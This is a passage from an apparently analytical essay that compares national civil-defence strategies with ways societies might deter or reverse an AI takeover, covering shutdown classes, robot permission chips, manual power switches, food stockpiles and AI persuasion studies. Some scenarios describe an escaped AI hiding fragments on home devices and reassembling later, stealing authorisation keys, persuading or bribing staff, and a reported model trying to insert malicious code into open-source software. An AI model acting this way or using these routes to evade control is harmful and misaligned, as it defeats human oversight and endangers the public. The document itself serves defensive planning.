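Gruetzemacher sorts the possible responses by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 affects at most one data centre, where the developer might isolate the AI or switch off its computers. Class 1 shuts down whole groups of data centres, disconnects networks and disables robots. Class 2 shuts down power and production over a wide area. He expects a big jump between Class 0 and Class 1, because an AI that has escaped one data centre has probably spread to many more than two or three.

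The response also depends on whether the AI is deliberately resisting. AI systems might cause a disaster just by reacting to each other too quickly, as automated traders can in a stock market crash. For accidents like this, he recommends automatic circuit breakers. American stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall very fast, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when a reading leaves the safe range. A circuit breaker should also disconnect the system if somebody tampers with it.

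He wants governments to escalate in steps against an AI that is deliberately resisting. More senior officials would have to authorise each further step, and the measures would stay in place until someone had checked that the threat was gone.

That check could take a long time. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its files among many people's phones and home computers and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the news reports that governments are turning the networks back on, the program reassembles the AI. The rebuilt AI might run very slowly, but it would have learnt from its first attempt. Governments would have to find the hidden pieces, replace the equipment or keep it switched off indefinitely. He thinks they are unlikely to replace the equipment or keep it off unless the damage has already been close to existential.

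### Keeping control recoverable

Gruetzemacher wants societies to be resilient in two ways. They should prevent any AI from getting into a position from which people could never remove it, and make sure that people could survive the emergency measures they might have to use.

For the first kind of resilience, he suggests listing all the conditions that must hold for people to be able to regain control, then building infrastructure that maintains them. He wants to rely on physical and mathematical limits, as the RAND report with Alice and Bob does. He gives two example conditions and says experts would have to refine both.

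#### Robots that need permission

The first condition is that robots stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renews their permission. The robots' hardware would enforce this, so new software could not override it.

In one possible design, a chip in each robot controls the power to its motors. Once a day the chip sends a random number to an authorisation centre, which signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The chip can check the signature without knowing the key. If the signature is valid, the motors stay on for another 24 hours. An AI that had taken over the robot's software could not forge a signature, and it could not reuse an old one because the number changes every day. Once people stopped signing, the AI would lose the use of the robot within a day. This would take little computing power, since five million robots renewing daily would send only about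 58 requests a second.

The people at the centre would still have to know when to stop signing. An AI that nobody had noticed would get its permissions as usual. If it stole the secret key, it could keep its own robots running and switch off everyone else's. A technical fault at the centre could also stop robots in factories and hospitals that had nothing to do with an AI. Several centres with separate keys would limit this damage. An AI might still buy or build robots without the chip.

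#### Switches that software cannot block

The second condition is that people can quickly shut down any large power station or grid by physical means that no cyberattack alone can block. Two people would have to authorise any restart on site, with physical proof of identity.

The switch has to cut the current directly. If it only sends a request to a computer, an intruder who controls the computer can ignore the request. Ukrainian engineers used manual equipment of this sort in 2015, though to restore power rather than cut it.

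Many data centres have backup generators, so a grid shutdown could leave the surrounding homes dark while the AI's computers kept running. Crews would also have to stop the generators or their fuel deliveries. A shutdown switch that workers can reach easily also makes sabotage easier, including by someone the AI has bribed or deceived.

### Would a government switch off the power?

A Class 2 shutdown would probably harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher therefore reserves it for cases where humanity is about to lose control permanently. But a government's threat to harm its own population so badly is hard to believe, and an AI might reasonably expect governments to hesitate until it was too late.

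Governments would also have to decide before they knew whether the alarm was real. A simple formula shows why preparation matters. A shutdown is worth ordering if

a × s × T > H

Here a is the probability that a takeover is really under way, s is the chance that the shutdown would stop it, T is the harm a takeover would do, and H is the harm the shutdown would do. Suppose T is 100 and s is 0.8. The values of H below are only illustrative.

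| Preparations | Harm from the shutdown (H) | How sure the government must be |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 75% |
| Stored food and medicine | 20 | 25% |
| Stored food and medicine, plus backup power | 8 | 10% |

An unprepared government has to wait until it is 75% sure, which could give the AI time to spread. Stored food and medicine let a government act much earlier, which makes its threat to act easier to believe. Gruetzemacher expects this second kind of resilience to help deter an AI as well as save lives.

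Acting earlier also means acting on more false alarms. A government that orders a shutdown when it is 25% sure a takeover is under way will be wrong three times out of four. An AI, or a hostile country, might fake a takeover to trick a government into blacking out its own cities.

Gruetzemacher wants extremely reliable confirmation before a Class 2 shutdown, but he admits it may not be available quickly. He suggests power station operators might need standing orders to shut down if they lose contact with the people in charge. Such orders would make the threat more believable, but an ordinary communications failure could then cause a catastrophe.

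### Food, medicine and backup power

The best estimates of the effects of a long shutdown are for food. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated how far harvests of four crops, which provide 57% of the calories people eat, would fall if the world lost its electricity grids. They fitted a statistical model to global data on yields, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery and climate, then reduced the inputs that depend on industry in the model.

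| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall in yield once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Stocks of fuel and fertiliser would make the first year less severe. The world's farms use fuel equivalent to about 111 million tonnes of oil a year, and stores would hold about 147 million tonnes' worth of diesel. Tractors could therefore run for a little over a year, leaving the petrol for essential transport. Fertiliser would be much scarcer, because factories would stop making it and the nitrogen left over from the previous year would cover only about an eighth of normal use. Soybeans would do relatively well at first because they can take nitrogen from the air, but their yields would fall sharply once the machinery stopped.

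Highly industrialised farms would lose the most. Yields in North America and Oceania would fall by about 30% in the first year and 48% after that, while in Africa they would fall by about 26% on average over both periods. Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75%.

Food supplies might fall by less than crop yields, because much of the world's maize and soy goes to animals. Moersdorf and colleagues expect people to slaughter most of their livestock, keep some cattle to pull ploughs, and eat the crops themselves. In other respects the estimates may be too optimistic, because they assume that supplies still reach farmers and food still reaches consumers, and they leave out any loss of modern seed varieties. The model is also rough, since it predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides.

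A deliberate shutdown might be much shorter than this scenario, because operators can switch off the power without damaging the large transformers that a solar storm can destroy. The harvest figures therefore matter most if governments have to keep the power off for months while they search for hidden copies of the AI. In the first weeks, cities would have more trouble with food deliveries, water pumps and medicines than with farming.

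#### What to store

Stored food would help in both a short and a long shutdown. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a worse disaster for farming, in which nobody can grow crops or catch fish. It concentrates on the United States, whose large food stores would allow more time to expand production of alternative foods. But it assumes that factories and power stations are undamaged, and most alternatives, such as protein grown on natural gas, need industry that a Class 2 shutdown would stop. Grain already in a warehouse would be more useful, if people could move and cook it.

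Gruetzemacher says that no state has acted on research into feeding people during a global catastrophe. This is a little unfair to countries such as Finland, which already stores grain. But Finland does so in case of war or the closure of the Baltic to shipping, not a worldwide blackout.

He mentions medicine and backup power only briefly. Finland's compulsory stocks of antibiotics are one model, but stocks of some other medicines, such as insulin, would be of little use without backup power to refrigerate them.

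Local power supplies, like the hydropower in Rovaniemi's exercise, could keep hospitals and water pumps running while the national grid was off. They could also power a data centre in the same city, so operators would need a way to disconnect the data centre separately. Gruetzemacher warns that losing natural gas in midwinter could be especially dangerous, which is an additional problem for cold countries.

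In *No Place to Hide*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 documents on resilience to global catastrophes, including the loss of infrastructure. They found that countries cope better if they are well governed, decentralised and able to feed themselves. They infer from general characteristics that Switzerland and Uruguay, among others, might withstand a loss of infrastructure, but this conclusion appears in none of the studies they reviewed. Even Australia, which did well against the widest range of disasters, would need foreign trade.

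### An AI's need for human workers

An AI that cut off everyone's electricity would have to keep its own supply going. If 5% of its chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after about 13 years. Without fuel and repairs for power stations, the power supply would fail much sooner, and a storm can bring down a line in minutes. Making new chips would be harder still, since it requires specialised machines, very pure chemicals and thousands of skilled workers in several countries.

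This gives people some protection, because an AI that planned ahead would have good reason not to destroy the society that maintained it for as long as it needed human workers. But that need gives people much less protection against takeover. Like the Russian planners in Ukraine, an AI could leave power stations intact for its own use, and it could pay, deceive or threaten the staff. A badly planned attack might also destroy the society the AI depended on and so shut the AI down, but too late to help the people it had harmed.

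Capable robots would remove much of this protection. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a single software update might one day be enough to put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. They are mainly concerned with robots controlled by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

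Their most detailed example is a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks nearby, while other vehicles block the roads and locomotives block the railways. The attack endangers about a million people who live or work in the area and disrupts a third of America's container shipping. Afterwards there may not be enough trained people to repair the damage, because robots have taken over much of that work.

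The shortage of repair workers is particularly important because if robots do most of the maintenance, people will depend on them, and an AI that controls the robots will no longer need people. A government would then find it much harder to order a Class 1 shutdown, since disabling the robots would also stop repairs to the power grid and water supply.

### Robots in 2026

Factories worldwide had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's main association. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China accounted for 59% of the new installations. IFR expects factories to install 806,000 robots a year by 2029, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 5 mil. de roboți industriali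 activi în fabrici, la nivel global* (2026).

Manufacturing workers still greatly outnumber industrial robots. In November 2026, IFR (2026) put the world average at 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66. Most are stationary mechanical arms that can weld a car but could not walk to a power station and replace a broken pump. Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

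Humanoid robots, which have a roughly human shape, would be more useful to an AI that wanted to replace workers, because they could use buildings and tools designed for people. Estimates of how many manufacturers shipped in the first half of 2026 vary considerably:

- about 19,100, according to Smart Analytics Global, reported in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026)
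- over 22,000, according to Counterpoint Research, reported in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026)
- nearly 25,000, according to the research firm IDC, reported by Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*
- over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to a Chinese industry alliance, reported in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026)

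Definitions may explain part of the difference. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree objects to counting robots with wheels instead of legs as humanoids. All the estimates show very rapid growth, and IDC and Smart Analytics Global both estimate that Chinese companies made at least 95% of the robots.

Few of these robots seem to do ordinary factory work. According to Counterpoint figures reported by El Diario Web, 33.6% went into entertainment, 27% into research and data collection, and 19% into guiding visitors in public places. Manufacturing and logistics together accounted for 17.7%, or about 3,900 robots. Smart Analytics Global instead puts more than 70% in industrial and commercial use, but "commercial" could include guiding visitors and performing at paid events.

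Other evidence supports the more modest estimate. The Bulgarian news site Taralej reports that IFR counted about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, some of them only to collect training data. Car makers that test humanoids usually have fewer than ten. According to The Robot Report, IFR thinks humanoids must match human dexterity and productivity before they can fill labour shortages. Long, complicated tasks remain one of their main weaknesses.

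Today's robots could not keep a power grid or a chip plant running without people. This could change quickly, because better software can give existing robots new skills. Smart Analytics Global expects annual robot shipments to reach half a million by 2030, and Taralej cites a Bank of America forecast of 1.2 million. The forecasts are too far apart to be very reliable, but both imply many more robots for an AI to commandeer.

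### Making robots harder to commandeer

Vermeer and colleagues recommend giving each robot only the abilities its job requires. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They also list more specific rules, but expect almost every effective restriction to make robots less useful. They do not estimate the costs in money. The table lists some of their options with the most obvious economic drawback of each.

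| Option | How it would help | Economic drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AGI out of the software that controls robots | A hijacked robot can do only a few kinds of work | Owners may need several specialised robots instead of one |
| Allow updates only by cable at approved charging stations | An AI cannot reprogram working robots from a distance | Robots must stop work, and urgent repairs to software take longer |
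| Block wireless signals except from authorised controllers | Hijackers have fewer ways in | Robots and their owners can share less information |
| Limit speed, strength and range of movement | Robots can do less physical damage | Some jobs take longer or become impossible |
| Require a safe shutdown mode that people can trigger by radio | People can stop robots that malfunction or fall under an AI's control | Makers must add equipment, and false alarms interrupt work |
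| Ban robots from the most sensitive sites | An AI has no machines to use there | Employers must pay people to do the work |

Some of these rules conflict. A radio receiver that lets people shut down a robot also gives an attacker another way to reach it, so the receiver would have to be very secure. Cable updates would not help if an AI broke into the manufacturer and hid its code in an official update, because the approved charging stations would then distribute that code to every robot.

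Vermeer and colleagues admit that bans would be hard to enforce. Companies might follow the wording of a ban while avoiding its purpose, and inspectors could not easily check millions of machines. Strict rules for American manufacturers might also help their Chinese competitors. RAND suggests that the United States could require foreign companies to meet the same standards before selling robots there, and could support its own robotics industry.

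The paper makes a good argument for acting early. Changing a design is cheaper before millions of people own the robot and depend on it. The argument applies better to humanoids than to industrial arms, since factories already have 5 million industrial arms.

RAND warns that human repair workers may become scarce, but its list includes no way to keep enough of them. Electricity and water companies could keep employing and training some people to work without robots. They would be paying for skills they seldom used, much as Switzerland paid for soldiers who spent the war on standby.

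### Detection, confirmation and other countries

Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover how to detect an escaped AI or how to verify that the danger is real. These are its most serious gaps, and he acknowledges them. He suggests that a catastrophic loss of control might be easier to detect than a small one. That is plausible once the AI has caused a lot of damage. But he also describes a short period after an escape when a very capable AI still depends on a few identifiable computers. Stopping it then would do the least harm, but it might not yet have done anything noticeable. OpenAI failed to notice even the attack on Hugging Face at the time.

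Gruetzemacher thinks AI developers are the only people likely to stop a hostile AI while a Class 0 response is still enough. He wants them to write their own emergency plans, report worrying behaviour and install internal circuit breakers.

A government has to verify whether an AI has escaped and whether it is resisting deliberately, because accidents and attacks require different responses. After a shutdown, the government has to verify whether every dangerous copy is gone. The framework depends on these answers but does not explain how to get them.

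He also admits he does not work out how countries would coordinate. An AI with copies in many countries could survive in any one that refused to act, and the others could reach it only by violating that country's sovereignty. Countries with little stored food would have the strongest reason to refuse, so a plan for a joint shutdown might have to include feeding them.

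## What the national defences depended on and what would correspond for AI

Switzerland, Taiwan, Finland and Ukraine all built their defence strategies on advantages that a government cannot create quickly. Switzerland had the Alps, Taiwan has the strait, Finland had reservists who reported for duty, and Ukraine had foreign suppliers and a few months' warning. A society that copied these strategies to protect itself from an AI would need substitutes for these advantages.

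The table compares seven conditions. In the third column, "published" means at least one author has applied the idea to AI in terms of civil defence or emergency planning. "Inferred" means the comparison is based only on the national cases.

| Condition | What it did for the states | Nearest counterpart against AI | Does it hold in 2026? | What would erode it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult terrain | Slowed invaders and forced them onto a few routes | Physical and mathematical limits (inferred) | Partly, since AI still needs power, chips and human workers | Capable robots, more equipment under remote control |
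| Mass mobilisation | Turned civilians into a large army | Operators, software maintainers and households that can manage without AI (published) | Mostly as proposals | Automation and lost skills |
| Social cohesion | Made people likely to resist | People who refuse and report an AI's requests (inferred) | Uncertain | More persuasive AI in constant contact with people |
| A border and an outside enemy | Showed everyone who was attacking and when | Limits on what AI can reach inside an organisation (inferred) | Weakly, since many firms already give AI agents access | Wider permissions, delegated decisions |
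| Warning time | Let reservists report and aircraft disperse | Tests before release, monitoring, incident reports (published) | Better for new abilities than for a particular attack | Faster AI, models that anyone can download |
| Outside help | Supplied weapons, money and spare parts | Regions and countries whose systems still work (published) | For local incidents | The same software everywhere |
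| An attacker busy elsewhere | Gave Germany and the Soviet Union better uses for their troops | Scarce computing power (inferred) | Partly | Cheaper AI, more data centres |

### Limits as durable as a mountain

Unlike the mountains that obstruct an invader, most computer defences need maintenance, and an attacker can reprogram them. A firewall, for example, needs constant updates, and an intruder who takes control of it can lock out its owners.

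The nearest counterpart to terrain is the set of physical and mathematical limits on which Vermeer and Heitzenrater base their safeguards. These limits vary a lot in how long they are likely to last, but some are at least as durable as a mountain. An AI will always need energy, and however intelligent it becomes, it cannot decrypt a message encrypted with a properly used one-time pad.

An air gap or a manual power switch is less durable than the Alps. Someone may plug in a cable for convenience or replace the switch with a remote-controlled one to save on staff. Like the explosives in Swiss bridges, these safeguards work only if people maintain them and are willing to use them.

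The shortage of capable robots is probably the least durable limit. Natural obstacles can disappear too, as when the sea near Viipuri froze in 1940. An AI's need for human technicians might last for decades or only a few years, so governments should not treat it as permanent.

Physical limits also protect only part of what people value. One of Guisan's commanders complained that the redoubt defended mountains while giving up most of the economy. Keeping computers offline has a similar drawback. It can make them very secure, but banks, hospitals and shops are useful largely because they are connected. If offline systems held a fifth of the prize in the first section's example, the AI could still seize 80 instead of 100, and the attack would be worth 0.6 × 80 − 20 = 28, well above the 10 from leaving things alone.

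The redoubt made more sense because the railway tunnels ran through it. By analogy, the strongest physical protection should go around the few things an AI could not do without, such as the controls of power stations and the machines that make chips. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* takes a similar approach, concentrating on what an AI needs to keep running. Gruetzemacher adds that if engineers close off the attacks that are certain to work, an AI has only uncertain ones left, which makes a takeover harder to plan.

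### Who the reservists would be

The idea of preparing a whole society for AI goes back at least to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The paper distinguishes between changing AI systems, for example by training them to refuse dangerous requests, and adapting society to the systems that exist anyway. Climate policy has a similar distinction between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world.

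They expect the first approach to become less effective as AI gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 required at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If training costs keep falling, governments will eventually have too many developers to supervise.

Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptation into three kinds of measure. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder to carry out or worse for whoever attempts it, defence reduces the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows. In a footnote, they match the two routes to avoidance with deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. One of their examples is a society that gradually hands important decisions to AI. To avoid this, governments could restrict automation in high-stakes jobs. Audits and whistleblower protection would be the defence,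 and a government agency with the power to remove harmful AI decision-makers would be the remedy. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and do not claim that they would work.

Two proposals from 2026 borrow directly from civil defence. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, draws on American preparations for nuclear war and terrorism. He recommends measures at every level of society:

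- Individuals keep some money in an account that their AI agent cannot touch.
- Companies cap the number of orders an agent can place in an hour.
- Infrastructure operators keep older or manual ways of running their systems.
- Local governments prepare for an AI failure that disrupts emergency communications.
- National governments use public education, technical help and insurance rules to encourage the rest.

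Jackson writes about frequent, smaller accidents and deliberately leaves out extreme scenarios. His paper is therefore a good argument that these preparations would be useful, but it gives no evidence that they would deter an AI from attempting a takeover.

The other proposal is *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) by George Franco, a retired US Army Special Forces lieutenant colonel. He thinks the United States could learn from the civil defence programmes of Sweden and Taiwan. He wants volunteers to learn first aid and rescue, communities to store food, fuel and medicine, and households to keep batteries and cash. He is mainly worried about people who use AI for cyberattacks.

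Together with the national cases, the two proposals suggest three groups that could do some of what reservists do, though neither proposal is about a takeover.

#### Operators

The first group is people who can run essential systems by hand, as Ukrainian engineers did in 2015. Franco suggests that inadequate planning for a manual shutdown and restart may have been a key lapse in the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which disrupted fuel supplies to the American East Coast. He recommends the American military's practice of having a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency method for anything important.

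The skill disappears if nobody practises it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can have the legal right and the physical access to switch off an AI, but be unable to do so in practice because it has no other way to do the work. Independent backup systems, people who still know the job and tested procedures for switching over make it easier to switch the AI off. Jackson admits that these backups cost money to maintain. The training could be fairly cheap. If a company with 1,000 operators gave each two days of manual practice a year, it would lose 2,000 working days, or a little under 1% of their time.

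#### Maintainers

The second group is the people who decide what software other people run. When Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project in July 2026, a volunteer maintainer rejected the code. Nobody had called up or trained this person for the task. Franco proposes screening people who control dangerous AI tools as the armed forces screen people with access to secrets, and sometimes requiring two of them to approve an action. The same rules might suit the maintainers of widely used software, although volunteers may not accept background checks for unpaid work.

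#### Households

The third group is much larger and has an easier job. Households with enough food, water and medicine for a few weeks make an emergency shutdown less harmful and therefore easier to order. They could also report strange behaviour by AI systems. Jackson proposes a public reporting scheme modelled on "See Something, Say Something", the American campaign against terrorism, though he notes that the original had limits in accuracy and value.

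Almost nobody has to join any of the three groups, unlike the Finnish reserve. Jackson recalls a worry from the years after the 11 September 2001 attacks that companies would not pay for protection if they expected trouble to reach them through less careful neighbours. Finland solves this with conscription and compulsory stockpiles. A voluntary scheme for AI would probably leave large gaps.

The number of defenders would also matter less than it does in a war. An AI can copy itself much faster than a country can train people, so human reservists could not expect to outnumber it. They would be useful for keeping essential services going and for refusing to help the AI.

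### Cohesion and persuasion

Soldiers and civilians have to be willing to resist, and an attacker that can talk them out of it may not need to fight. Invaders have long tried this with leaflets and broadcasts, but an AI could hold a separate conversation with each person.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well leading AI models argue compared with people. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group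 chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The best human persuaders could win £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
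| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted eight hours and let the debaters see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but it did not clearly improve their results. The AI stopped doing better than the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. It normally answered with about 294 words in less than a second, whereas debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half.

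The likely reason is that a fast AI can fit more claims into a conversation. The fast AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the slowed AI. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were barely more likely to feel deceived when more of the claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

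Most of the effect on opinion faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to tell apart from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

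#### Is persuasion a weak route for an AI?

Vermeer and Heitzenrater want safeguards that would force a superintelligent AI to rely on methods with a significant chance of failure or detection. Gruetzemacher's summary gives the example of persuading people. The experiments partly support this view. Among participants who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, so even a very good persuader failed about half the time. Agreeing with a policy or giving away a few pence is also much easier than sabotaging a power station. Hackenburg and colleagues add that an AI may have trouble reaching the people it wants to persuade, and that strangers in a paid survey may react differently from people in other settings.

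But an AI trying to get into a building needs only one person to open the door. That person has to stay convinced for only a few minutes, so it matters little if the persuasion fades later. The AI can also keep trying different people until somebody reports it.

Suppose an AI approaches employees one at a time and stops when one of them either helps or reports it. Each employee helps with probability s, reports it with probability r, and otherwise ignores the request. The chance that the AI gets help before anyone reports it is

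s / (s + r)

The figures below are illustrative, and they assume that the AI never runs out of employees and that one report is enough to stop it.

| Chance of helping (s) | Chance of reporting (r) | AI gets help first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 33% |
| 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 5% | 45% | 10% |

Doubling the AI's persuasiveness raises its chance from 20% to 33%. If employees become less likely to report it and r falls from 20% to 5%, its chance rises to 50%. The RAND view therefore depends heavily on whether people report the AI. Employers can encourage this by making reports easy and not punishing false alarms. An AI that contacted everyone at the same moment would do better than in the table, because the first report might come too late.

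Requiring two people to agree would help a great deal if they decided independently. With s at 5% and r at 20%, the chance that an AI wins over both members of a pair before anyone in any pair reports it is below 1%. But the same AI could talk to both of them, so their decisions might not be independent.

The result for the slowed AI suggests that organisations could also defend themselves by limiting the length and speed of messages that reach people in sensitive jobs, or by requiring staff to wait before acting on an unusual request. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the message limit only in political conversations, so it is an inference that it would also work in a control room.

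#### Public opinion

A government also needs public support to switch off an AI that millions of people use. Both the AI and the company that owns it could argue against the decision. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain influence by choosing which positions their models will argue for. The fading of persuasion over time is more reassuring here than for a single guard, because a political majority has to last. However, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and nobody has shown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

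Finland surveys its citizens' will to defend the country. A government could similarly ask people each year whether they would accept a week without AI services in an emergency. A high figure might deter an AI that read it, though people would be guessing about an experience they have never had.

### An attacker that people invited in

When Soviet troops crossed the Finnish border in 1939, everyone knew who the enemy was, and the invasion united the Finns. An AI would not have to cross a border. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which almost a quarter of companies already using AI made at least moderate use of AI agents, but only one in five had a mature system for governing them.

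The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, calls an agent of this kind a "synthetic insider threat". The company has authorised the agent's access, so defences that detect unauthorised access do not stop it. Many agents also keep passwords and other credentials indefinitely and do not need approval for each action. Anyone who takes over such an agent gains access to every account it can use.

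The nearest thing to a border would be a set of barriers inside the organisation. Jackson recommends giving agents narrow, temporary access and recording what each of them does. He also wants ways to tell agents' network traffic from other traffic and to block it if necessary. An attack would be harder to recognise than a soldier crossing a national border, because an agent that opens an unusual file may just be doing its job.

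An AI that people know as a helpful assistant is also unlikely to unite them against it the way an invasion does. Some would see its owners or a foreign government as the real enemy, and others might defend it.

#### Control without a seizure

AI systems could end up running society without attacking anyone. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and markets serve human interests partly because they cannot function without people. A state needs citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in its army. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people even more than elections do.

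They expect the protection to weaken in stages. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper and faster, and companies that insist on close human supervision fall behind. Workers now receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. As wages shrink, businesses have less reason to produce what people want. As more of the state's taxes come from AI companies instead of workers, it has less reason to keep the population educated and content. Some oil-rich states already depend less on their citizens in this way. If AI also takes over policing and defence, fewer people could refuse an order.

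Kulveit and colleagues object to the obvious remedy, having the government share out the wealth that AI produces, because people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The state could stop depending on people without any AI misbehaving, because each one could be doing what its owner asked.

Competition between countries makes it hard to opt out of delegating to AI. Suppose a country keeps people in charge and grows by 3% a year, while its rival delegates more to AI and grows by 5%. After 20 years, the first country's economy is about a third smaller than it would have been at the rival's rate. The country may then worry that it can no longer defend itself.

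*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. It is right to question this assumption, since a long pause would give people time to change the rules. People can also have political influence without doing paid work, as pensioners do when politicians compete for their votes. But pensioners live in states that still need human officials and soldiers, so their example is only partly reassuring.

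Although deterrence cannot prevent this kind of handover, total defence might slow it down. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that states expanded education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. By this reasoning, Finland's reserve both threatens an invader with losses and keeps the Finnish state dependent on ordinary Finns. A country that relied on AI for its defence would lose this dependence on its citizens.

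Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests asking whether people could take the work back from AI in practice. Governments could test this directly by having a hospital or tax office work for a week without AI, much as Finland tested its power supply in Rovaniemi.

### Warning time

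A militia or a reserve is of little use without some warning. Finland had weeks to call up its reservists in 1939, and Ukraine's allies had months to send weapons before the invasion.

For AI, general warning is easier to get than warning of a particular attack. Developers can test a new model before releasing it, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing the most advanced models in stages so that society has time to adapt. An American executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day government review before developers deploy such models. A month is long enough to repair some software, but not to train operators or build up food stocks.

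It may be less than a month. According to Small Wars Journal, American companies were soon using Chinese models that anyone could download, with abilities similar to those of Claude Mythos. Once developers publish a model this way, nobody can release it in stages or take it back.

Getting warning of a particular attack is harder. An army has to move troops and fuel towards the border, where satellites can photograph them. An AI can prepare by sending messages and running programs, which it also does in its ordinary work. Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. The incidents of July 2026 were slower, but OpenAI and AISI still noticed them late.

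If reserve operators need six hours to reach their posts and an attack takes two, they can help only with the recovery. Fast attacks require defences that are always on, such as automatic circuit breakers and a permanent watch on the most important networks. Automatic devices cost less to keep ready than Swiss soldiers did, but they also react to false alarms.

Local officials could gain some time by preparing. Jackson recommends that emergency managers find out which organisations in their area use AI that could affect others, and get to know the people who run it, so that somebody calls them when things start to go wrong. He also wants them to settle in advance whether they have the legal authority to cut off a data centre. Without preparation, he warns, they might not work out what to shut down before the damage was done.

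People also have to believe a warning, and Ukraine's government did not believe the ones it received before the invasion. An AI developer might be just as tempted to wait for better evidence if its most profitable product seemed to be misbehaving.

### Outside help

Ukraine's neighbours could help to keep its grid running because the war had left their own factories and power stations intact.

A large AI attack might leave fewer places able to help. Franco notes that the United States usually deals with disasters by sending crews and supplies from unaffected regions. He warns that an AI-enabled attack could hit many regions at once, so each community should be ready to manage alone for a while. The same reasoning applies to countries. Many run the same operating systems and rent computers from the same few cloud companies, so a flaw in one country's systems often exists in its allies' systems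 too.

Using different systems could therefore give countries some of the protection of an alliance. If a group of countries used different software for their power grids, or kept some grids under manual control, an AI would have to defeat each of them separately. Countries whose grids still worked could send the others engineers, food and spare parts. However, engineers trained on one system may not be able to repair another, and small countries can seldom afford to develop their own.

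### An attacker with other uses for its forces

Switzerland and Finland both benefited from larger wars that kept a stronger neighbour's troops busy elsewhere. Even if an invasion looked worthwhile on its own, the neighbour could have better uses for those troops.

The formula can include what the attacker could gain by using its troops elsewhere in V, the value of leaving the defender alone. If an invasion is worth 40 to the attacker but the same troops could gain 60 in another place, the attacker will go there, even if the defender has done nothing to make itself harder to conquer.

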